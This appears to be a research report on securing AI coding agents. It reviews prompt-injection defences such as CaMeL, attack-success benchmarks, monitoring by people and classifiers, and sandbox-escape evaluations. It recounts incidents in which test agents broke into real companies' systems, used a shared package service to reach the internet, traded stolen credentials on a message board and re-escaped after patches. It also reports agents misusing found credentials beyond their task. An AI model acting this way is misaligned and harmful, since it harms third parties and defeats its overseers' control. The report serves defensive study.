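CaMeL can fail when agents delegate to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL. The first read a database of job applicants, the second summarised the results, and the third sent the summary to a colleague. An instruction in the database passed into the summary. The third agent received the summary as part of its orders and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Their fix gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. No attack in their benchmark succeeded against it.

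Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before any tool runs. If a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, their program looks for any path through the plan that skips the approval. If it finds one, it reports the path to the model, which can repair the plan. CaMeL alone would find the problem only when it reached that step, perhaps after hours of work.

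CaMeL's tracking also has leaks. The interpreter tags a variable only when the program changes it, so an attacker can sometimes learn a secret from something the program did not do, such as change a variable. Garby and colleagues built a language for writing agents, with a computer-checked proof that its tracking has no such leaks. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its rules on. To complete that many, the agent can declare some untrusted data acceptable, and both successful attacks used that exception.

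Neither Claude Code nor Codex follows the two-model pattern, because in both the model that chooses the actions also reads the tool results. Parts of the idea are in use, however. The auto mode classifier decides without reading tool results, much like Willison's privileged model. Narisetty and colleagues also mention a deployed form of FIDES, a design from Microsoft researchers that chooses one action at a time while hiding tool results from the planner. They warn that the deployed version treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

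### What the guarantee leaves open

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means only trusted information determines which sequences of tool calls are possible. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but cannot add a new one. CaMeL's rules provide a second guarantee by limiting which data may go into which calls. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that both guarantees depend on a trustworthy request and correct rules. Even then, several permitted transfers might combine into a forbidden one.

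The guarantee does not ensure that the data is true. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In an attack they call branch steering, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already had a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

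Something similar could happen to the nightly agent without any hidden instruction. A stranger could report that the program wrongly rejects large files, when the size limit protects it from an attack. The agent would follow its plan and remove the limit. Training a model to ignore injected instructions would not help either, because the report contains a false claim and no instructions. To avoid the mistake, the agent would need to understand why the limit was there.

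CaMeL also does not try to stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary, which may be all an attacker needs if a person acts on it. It does not protect a user who pastes in a hostile prompt, as the employee did in Anthropic's phishing exercise, because it treats the user's request as trusted. The agents in AISI's exercise went wrong without any injection, and CaMeL's privileged model could also write a bad plan without one. CaMeL's rules would block that plan only if someone had written a rule against what it did.

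Willison is uneasy about designs that require users to think about security rules, which he still finds hard even after two decades in the field. Rules that are too strict also bring back frequent approval requests.

### Where prevention overlaps with containment

CaMeL's supporters and people who put containment first both want ordinary software outside the model to make the final decision, so that a misled model cannot override it. Containment limits what the agent can reach, while CaMeL limits where particular data can go.

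Some newer designs belong to both camps. In *LACUNA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model write each action as code, which a compiler checks against the permitted tools and data before any of it runs. They say they try only to limit what hostile text can do once it influences the model, not to prevent that influence.

Each check also covers cases that the other misses. If the nightly agent is allowed to post on the project's public page, a simple proxy cannot detect whether a post quotes an unpublished security report. CaMeL can block the post because the report's tag restricts it to the maintainers. CaMeL cannot monitor what a test does while it runs, but a virtual machine can keep the test away from the maintainers' files. Bouras and colleagues likewise recommend a sandbox alongside CapScope, because even a permitted test command runs code from the project.

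## How often agents are still compromised, and how soon anyone notices

Containment would matter less if attackers rarely compromised agents, or if someone always noticed in time to prevent damage. Developers publish figures on both, but they mostly test their own products, and their tests differ.

### One attempt and a hundred

Gray Swan, a security company that runs contests in attacking AI systems, maintains a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming. Anthropic reports that on this benchmark, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could revise the text after seeing each response.

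If each of the 100 attempts had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

The reported figure is lower, but rounding alone could explain the difference. Any rate from 0.05% to just under 0.15% rounds to 0.1%, and a rate of 0.057% would give about 5.5% after 100 independent attempts.

Repeated attempts at the same target are also not independent. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success in 5% of a benchmark's scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts in each scenario, the attacker succeeds in only 4.3% of scenarios, because most of them can't be won. Learning from failures raises the success rate, so the reported rate reflects both effects.

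Results for other Claude models suggest that this unevenness is real. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan test of very strong attacks, and VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for two newer models on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark. The fourth column shows the results expected if attempts were independent.

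| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | If independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.7, Agent Red Teaming | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
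| Opus 5, IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Rounding cannot explain the gap between 99% and 63%. Some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

The lower figures offer an operator little comfort because they are averages over many scenarios, and the nightly agent, which does the same job every night, is only one scenario. In the invented example, if that were one of the weak scenarios, an attacker with 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of getting in. The maintainers can't tell from the average whether their scenario is a weak one.

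### The newest results from developers

Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, compared it with other companies' models in its system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. According to the card, which Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the test as 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces.

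OpenAI's tests give a different figure for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded, compared with about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. The indirect figure matters more for the nightly agent, since strangers can reach it through what it reads. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October card gives the newer GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% for robustness to indirect injection, so about 2.9% of attacks succeeded. That is a modest improvement if the two tests are comparable.

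*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports much worse results with a stronger attacker. A group of AI agents searched for successful injections in 100 invented scenarios, making up to 320 attempts at each. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model and the most robust in the study, resisted every attempt in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 attempts and in 66% over all 320. Three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each resisted every attempt in only 1% of scenarios.

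Those figures probably overstate the danger of theft or sabotage, because the attacker's goal was an arbitrary action unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a blood pressure reading while the agent booked a tutor. A model that has learned to refuse obvious theft had no obvious harm to detect in these actions. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps into a harmful action, and that a model should not follow instructions found in a tool result in any case.

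They had also switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models. A smaller test kept those defences on and used malicious goals. In that test, a weaker attacker had 25 attempts at each of 80 scenarios and succeeded in 6 of them against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash. The tests differ in too many ways to show how much of the drop came from the outside defences.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public Gray Swan competition held in late 2025, whose partners included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, participants scored only if they made the agent take a harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it.

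Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds (35%), so someone who reads only the per-attempt rate could badly underestimate a patient attacker.

Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants did not seem to be running out of attacks. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time when the researchers tried them on the other models. An operator who switches to a different company's model may therefore still be vulnerable to the same attacks.

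The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation up to the point of the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, and warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use.

### What has changed since 2025

Models have become much harder to attack since Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve published defences they tested in 2025. In an early benchmark cited by Syed and colleagues, fixed injections worked on a GPT-4 agent about one time in four. By mid-2025, according to Kurakin and colleagues, such attacks no longer worked on leading models.

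Human attackers are also finding fewer attacks that work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026, most recently in August. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks carried over from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

But attacks can now be automated. *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained an automated attacker because its latest models had little room left to improve their scores on the common robustness tests. When OpenAI rebuilt part of the public competition, the automated attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human participants in 13%, according to IT Brief UK.

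A model's score depends on which model writes the attacks, so it can fall even if the model itself stays the same. In the Google DeepMind study, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all 150 attempts in 73% to 77% of scenarios when Flash models wrote the attacks, but in only 34% when Argon wrote them. Argon resisted the Flash models' attacks in every scenario. An operator who keeps her agent on an old model will face attackers using newer ones.

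### What an operator can learn from a benchmark rate

Benchmark rates are useful for comparing models on the same test, especially if the test resembles the agent's job, but much less useful for predicting how often an agent will be compromised. In the coding tests that VentureBeat describes, none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded. When it operated a graphical interface, 200 attempts gave the attacker a 78.6% chance of success, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

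Opus 4.6 also guarded a secret as an email agent in a public challenge that Willison (2026) describes, and all of the about 6,000 attempts to extract it failed. If those attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the success rate would probably be below 0.05% (three divided by 6,000, a standard rule of thumb). However, a skilled attacker's attempts are not typical. Willison thinks the developers' training has made these attacks much harder, but he still would not use such an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

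These results are mildly encouraging for the nightly agent, which writes code and doesn't operate a screen. Coding was also the safest setting in the public competition, where 2.5% of attack attempts succeeded, compared with 4.8% against agents that used other tools. But Dziemian and colleagues suspect that their coding scenarios resembled the models' safety training more than the others did. A bug report that requires the agent to follow a stranger's steps may be less familiar to the model.

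A benchmark rate also doesn't account for how often attacks will happen. Two projects can run the same model and have very different risks if one receives one hostile report a year and the other receives fifty. Most tests are short. In the competition and the Google DeepMind study, the agent encountered one planted text and had one turn to respond. An agent that works all night reads many files and reports, any of which could be hostile, and what it reads in one may affect how it handles the next.

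### How well people and classifiers catch bad actions

When an agent goes wrong, a person or a program may still stop it. Claude Code's users approve about 93% of its requests, and Anthropic says that the more requests they see, the less attention they pay to each one. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the product's launch.

The 93% approval rate does not by itself prove that users were inattentive, because a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were sensible. Measuring attention would require mixing harmful requests in with ordinary ones and counting how many of the harmful ones users approved. The result would matter even for unattended runs, because an operator who leaves the agent unattended loses only the protection her attention was providing.

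Auto mode's classifier has more direct measurements. Anthropic tested it on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% by mistake |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

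The 17% comes from about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could easily be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected those 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Actions that nobody noticed are missing from the set, and they may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

In these 52 "overeager" actions, the agent was trying to help and went too far, for example by using a password it happened to find. They were not injections, so multiplying the 17% by an injection rate would give a wrong estimate of how many attacks get through. The artificial attempts to send data out are closer to what an injected agent might do, but Anthropic generated them, and a real attacker would keep adjusting until something passed.

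A test of the model and its safeguards together is a better guide. According to The Space Lab, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time without auto mode's safeguards, and none succeeded in 129 scenarios with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls the model nearly immune within Anthropic's own software. By the same rule of thumb as before, though, attacks could still succeed in about 2% of similar scenarios.

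Because harmful actions are rare, even a 0.4% rate of mistaken refusals can mean that most refusals are mistakes. Suppose one action in a thousand is overeager. Out of 100,000 actions, auto mode would stop about 83 of the 100 overeager ones and block about 400 harmless ones, so more than four in five of its refusals would be mistakes. That is tolerable when the agent can try another approach, but a maintainer who had to review all 483 refusals in the morning would soon develop approval fatigue.

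### Three months before anyone noticed

The best-documented evidence on detection comes from Anthropic's hacking tests. On 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

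Anthropic had told Claude to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a simulated network, and no attacker had compromised these agents. The network isolation that should have contained them was missing because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environments.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour. In the sixth run, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

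Anthropic identified all three of these incidents on 24 July, about three to four months after the earliest, which occurred in April. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed anything. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar credits the company with auditing itself and disclosing the results, but thinks the timeline "leaves room for improvement".

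The review also missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic found it in August, in one of the test runs that its first search had overlooked, while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The total is now four incidents in seven runs.

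Anthropic already had the records, and it found the first three incidents within a day of starting to look. Each of the seven runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so hourly checks would have given several chances to intervene. Anthropic agrees that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

These runs are a poor guide to how often an ordinary agent will misbehave. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the models had been told to attack something, and Anthropic had removed the safeguards it normally adds to released models. The delay in noticing is more informative, because a hacking test's log is no harder to read than a coding job's. If anything, a company testing dangerous abilities has more reason than most to check.

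Closer monitoring can shorten the delay before anyone notices, which was three days in AISI's case. But an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June 2026 OpenAI did not act on one.

### Would a monitor have caught it?

Anthropic later tested its monitors on the three incidents from the July review. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated.

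Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up, and said Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, they concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had acted recklessly. They now say they should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what it had written.

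This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's commentary from auto mode's classifier. It also means that a maintainer who reads the nightly agent's own account in the morning may be reassured about a run that went badly, so she would do better to look at the agent's actions first.

All of these tests took place after the fact, when Anthropic knew what to look for. They show that catching such behaviour was possible, but give little idea of how often the monitors will catch unfamiliar kinds.

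### What the numbers support for an unattended run

Suppose ten determined attackers target the nightly agent each year, with independent chances of success. If each has a 2% chance, as in the test of Opus 5 with 15 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is 18%. At 5.5% each, as for Opus 4.7 with 100 attempts, it is 43%. At 34% each, as for Gemini 4 Argon against the strongest attacker, it is 98%. The number of attackers is invented and the tests aren't comparable, so these results don't show which model is best. But even 18% is too high for an agent that holds the credentials for publishing software to thousands of users.

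The same 18% rate might be acceptable for an agent that can only waste a night's work. Models have recently improved enough to make a difference in that case, and an operator who picks a robust model and turns on a blocking classifier may reasonably add no other defence. The case for a hard limit gets stronger when the agent can reach more valuable things, because the measured rates have fallen a lot but not to zero.

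Detection does not fully protect the most valuable secrets, because an agent can leak a token in one request and the people in these cases took days or months to notice. A blocking monitor is fast enough to stop a leak, but auto mode's results still include misses.

Several measurements that an operator would want do not seem to be public. One is how often agents in ordinary use encounter hostile text. Another is how often attacks succeed over a whole night's work when the model, the classifier and the sandbox are all in place and the attacker adapts to them together. Gray Swan's newest contest, a three-week bug bounty described in *Beam Model Technical Report*, is a step towards measuring this, because participants attack agent products in the form that customers use.

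Developers also differ in what they report. When VentureBeat compared their documents for models current in spring 2026, Anthropic gave injection results for four kinds of use and showed how success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind, and Google gave none. OpenAI and Google have published more since, but an operator still cannot compare the figures for the models she is considering.

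The number of undetected compromises is the least certain figure. Published detection delays cover only the cases someone eventually noticed, so the typical delay may well be longer. A developer could measure this by planting harmless, known violations in its own live runs, then reporting how many its monitors caught and how long each detection took.

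## Whether the boundaries hold

The case for containment depends on limits working once they are set. In the earlier invented example, restricting the nightly agent's access cut the damage from a compromise from $500,000 to $50,000, while a more resistant model made compromises ten times rarer. Suppose the limit fails in one compromise out of ten. The restricted agent would then cause the full $500,000 loss on 0.01% of nights (0.1% × 10%), as often as an agent using the more resistant model. Either way, the chance of at least one such loss in a year would be 3.6%. The limit protects better against ruin than the more resistant model only if it holds in more than nine compromises out of ten.

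That average doesn't show how boundaries fail, because a flaw that has been exploited once can probably be exploited again. Agents have become good at finding flaws, as OpenAI discovered in the summer of 2026.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company ran the test without the cyber-misuse filters, standing instructions and reviewing model that it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. Two models took part in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that carried out most of it. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

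Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Agents often need to install software packages, but OpenAI did not want the containers to contact public registries directly. Instead, a shared package service (Artifactory) inside OpenAI's research network fetched packages from the internet and passed them on.

That service was the weak point. Its job was to deliver packages, but the separation between the sandbox and the internet and the separation between runs both depended on it. It could contact the internet, so an agent that gained control of its requests could too. Many runs also used the same credentials for it, and those credentials let an agent store files as well as download packages.

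On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file it needed stored a note on the service asking for someone to upload it. Agents in other runs found such notes and began to leave their own. The shared credentials let them do this without exploiting anything. OpenAI calls the result a message board. Agents later used it to share techniques and stolen credentials, so one run's discoveries could help later runs. Someone estimating a single run's blast radius would normally assume that the run starts from nothing, which was not true here.

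By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. OpenAI had several warnings over the next two months:

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board or its significance |
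| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The package service had failed under heavy agent activity, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared credentials and blocked the known flaws, then resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
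| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI responded quickly on 5 July and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, the next day. But by 8 July agents were back on the internet through a previously unknown flaw. They also found a new way to leave each other messages. OpenAI had fixed specific flaws, but the sandbox was still connected to the internet through a shared service.

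### What the agents reached

On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The controls worked as designed, but the agent then got out through the package service, which it was permitted to use.

The agents were looking for the answers to their test, and they inferred that Hugging Face might host them. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they used these and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run their own code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for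 Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They edited a private code repository, but the change never reached production.

The agents also stored data in a user's account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and took over a customer's application running at Modal, a cloud provider. Modal says its own isolation held.

On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. They also used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to take over a machine that ran the containers. Agents built on a different internal model found keys that earlier runs had left in the package service's storage, and used them to regain administrator control. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

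Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The companies connected the two cases on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found OpenAI's package service and the outside account where the agents stored data.

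Evidence from both companies ties OpenAI's agents to the break-in. The explanation of what the agents were trying to do and the history of missed warnings come from OpenAI's own records. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings.

### How far the incident applies to other agents

The conditions were unusual. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The research model's training had also sometimes rewarded it for probing its surroundings. Agents that had more room to reason were more likely to join the message board, which is worrying for long runs on hard problems. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its product instructions and software could cut attacks on infrastructure in this test to less than 1%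 of their earlier rate.

The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a coding agent will try to break out, but better evidence of whether boundaries hold. Filters and instructions affect whether an agent tries to escape, but the flaws in the package service existed either way. Ordinary coding work gives an agent no motive to escape, but a stranger's bug report could provide one if it took over an equally skilled agent.

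The rebuilt nightly run has a similar connection, because its proxy lets the agent download libraries from a registry. A flaw in that proxy could give the agent access to the rest of the internet. The maintainers could install the usual libraries before the agent starts and then cut off the registry. The cloud version of Codex takes this approach by default, but cuts off the whole internet. Without the registry, the nightly agent would fail on any bug that needed a library not installed in advance, and it would still need its connection to the model provider.

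### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the test environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. High-risk runs are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that provides cached access for particular jobs. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model.

Two layers of network control now surround these runs, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. OpenAI also wants to prevent a compromised run or service from changing its own network boundary. It is adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and building tools that use its own models to repeatedly attack the environment to find new holes. It has also started to define who must respond to misbehaving agents and who can order a run to stop. Defining these roles earlier might have changed the decision on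 27 June.

A second barrier adds little protection if the agent can go around both. Suppose a sandbox and a separate firewall each have a 5% chance of containing a flaw that an agent finds within a year. If the flaws are independent and an escape requires both, the chance of an escape is 0.25%. If a shared package service also has a 5% chance of such a flaw, and that flaw lets the agent bypass both barriers, the chance of an escape rises to just over 5%. A third barrier on the same path as the first two would barely reduce it.

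### Settings that load too early

Boundaries also fail in ways that require much less skill. In the hacking tests that Anthropic reviewed after OpenAI's disclosure, the network isolation was missing. Other failures come from the order in which a program performs its steps.

Claude Code asks the user whether she trusts a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that took effect before she could answer. In the most direct case, a project's settings file contained a command for Claude Code to run at startup. Claude Code read the settings before asking about trust, so a developer who had downloaded a stranger's project just to inspect it would already have run the stranger's command when the question appeared. The attack did not depend on the model, which had not yet done anything.

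Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything in the project's settings. The company advises other developers to be as wary of opening a project or loading its settings as of a request from the internet.

Nobody is there to answer the question during an unattended run, so the operator has to decide beforehand whose settings the agent will load. The nightly agent's maintainers control the main version of their code, so they can reasonably trust the settings in it. If they later had the agent test code changes proposed by strangers, a stranger could also supply the settings. In that case, the program that starts the run should load settings only from the maintainers' version.

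### Programs that trust the agent's files

A program outside the sandbox may run something that the agent wrote inside it, as in OpenAI's example of the altered code-formatting tool.

Agents created the same danger during the OpenAI incident. They replaced a trusted system image in the package service's storage with one of their own, so any later job that requested the trusted image could have run theirs instead. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any job had run the replacement. Cline's shared cache carried a similar risk.

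Making the sandbox stronger does not solve this problem, because the agent never has to break through it. The operator has to work out which programs, such as editors, test runners and version control, will later read the agent's files. She can make particular files read-only, as Codex does with the .git folder, but she may not know about every file those programs run. It is safer to treat all the agent's output as untrusted, as the rebuilt nightly run does.

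Claude Code's option to run a command outside its sandbox is a related weakness. Anthropic warns that persuasive hostile text or a tired user's click could trigger it. In the first version of Cowork, by contrast, no program outside the virtual machine was authorized to grant an exception.

### Standard components and custom ones

Anthropic reports that the standard isolation tools in its products, the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp, have been dependable. The failure was in an allowlist proxy that Anthropic had written itself, which let data leave through an approved destination. Its engineers already considered custom parts the most likely to break. Well-resourced attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp since long before AI agents existed, so when Anthropic prepared claude.ai to run code, it focused its review on the newer parts it had built around them.

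This is good advice for an operator deciding what to build herself, but it comes from one company's experience with three products, and undiscovered flaws can't be counted. Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier research that documented vulnerabilities in gVisor's network software. In the OpenAI incident, agents got through the Linux kernel and Artifactory, neither of which OpenAI wrote. Artifactory's main purpose, though, is to store and deliver packages, whereas gVisor exists to isolate hostile code. An established product may still be weak when used for protection it was not mainly built to give.

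*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a test from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. In the test, leading models could reliably escape containers with common configuration mistakes and sometimes succeeded in harder scenarios. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) notes that every escape used an already known weakness. Operators can check for configuration mistakes and install updates without being kernel experts, so they can control a good share of the danger.

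### When an exit is open

A skilled agent may be able to escape a flawed sandbox, but it does no harm outside unless it leaves. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested whether Anthropic's models would stay inside their sandboxes. Both work for Anthropic, which published the results on 24 November 2026.

Siren uses 26 sandboxes, from light separation to full virtual machines. Each has a configuration mistake or a publicly known flaw. The researchers chose flaws that are easy to find, so that the test would measure the agent's willingness to escape more than its skill at escaping. The agent receives a routine system-administration task, which in some cases it cannot finish from inside the sandbox. The researchers put something that would help outside the sandbox, such as a credential, an important file or an imitation of an internet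 service. A second sandbox surrounds the first, so an agent that gets out cannot cause real damage.

The researchers built more than 1,700 scenarios from these sandboxes. Some of the texts in the scenarios urge the agent to search thoroughly or say that the work is urgent, but none permits it to leave the sandbox. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), the researchers used Claude to write and test these texts, and AI judges discarded any that were unrealistic or allowed the agent to leave.

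Six Claude models went through the scenarios without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. The four newest (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They misused what was there in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for the older Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Misuse here means doing something that no reasonable reading of the scenario would allow. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case, in which the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and ran a command with it, having concluded that its task allowed this.

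O’Rahilly and Kaviani then tried three ways to keep the models inside:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Describing the sandbox to the model and stating six rules | Models reached outside 68% to 96% less often |
| Giving the model a tool to report flaws in the sandbox | The share of scenarios in which models reached outside fell by 7 to 33 percentage points |
| Having auto mode's classifier check commands from recorded cases of misuse | It blocked the first command aimed at the bait in 96% to 100% of cases |
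| All three together | Misuse fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5 |

For example, the rules forbid the agent to read the host computer's files outside its workspace or use credentials unrelated to its task. It must also stop and notify someone if it needs access it doesn't have. With the rules stated, the newest models reached outside their boundaries in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. Since the rules cut every model's rate by at least 68%, Mythos 5 without them must have done so in roughly three quarters of scenarios or more.

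An operator can state the rules in a few minutes, so there is little reason to leave them out. With the full set of measures in place, however, two models completed about nine percentage points fewer of the tasks that they could have finished within the boundaries.

Anthropic warns that Siren's rates do not estimate how often agents break out in ordinary use, since the scenarios are deliberately tempting. Anthropic also cannot fully explain why the newer models do better. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that O’Rahilly told Wired that training against crossing boundaries could be a main reason. But Anthropic says this training is not enough to explain the result for Mythos 5.2.

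The newest models also raised the possibility that they were in a test more often, in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. If that suspicion kept them within the boundaries, they may behave worse in a real run. Training could also have produced both the suspicion and the restraint, and the researchers cannot tell which explanation is right.

The classifier would probably do worse on new cases, because the researchers tuned it on the cases they used to test it. They also tested it only on shell commands.

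Siren provides little evidence about prompt injection because its texts never tell the agent to leave the sandbox. A hostile bug report could do so and claim that the maintainers had approved it. A written rule is also only a model-level defence. If an agent in a flawed sandbox met one situation as tempting as Siren's every week and reached outside in 2% of them, it would have about a 65% chance of doing so at least once in a year. Anthropic therefore says that these measures do not replace a correctly configured and updated sandbox.

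### A supervisor the agent cannot reach

People who put containment first can reply that all of these failures are reasons to build better boundaries. For example, Airlock, the research prototype from Abdollahi and colleagues, runs the supervisor, the program that checks the agent's requests, in its own virtual machine, which the processor protects from both the agent and the host computer.

The agent's machine can reach the network and storage only through the supervisor, using one channel for network traffic and one for files. Suppose the nightly agent took complete control of its machine and tried to send the maintainers' token to a stranger. The token would be in the supervisor's machine, where the agent could not read it. Any request to the stranger's address would still have to pass the supervisor's rules, and the supervisor would log it.

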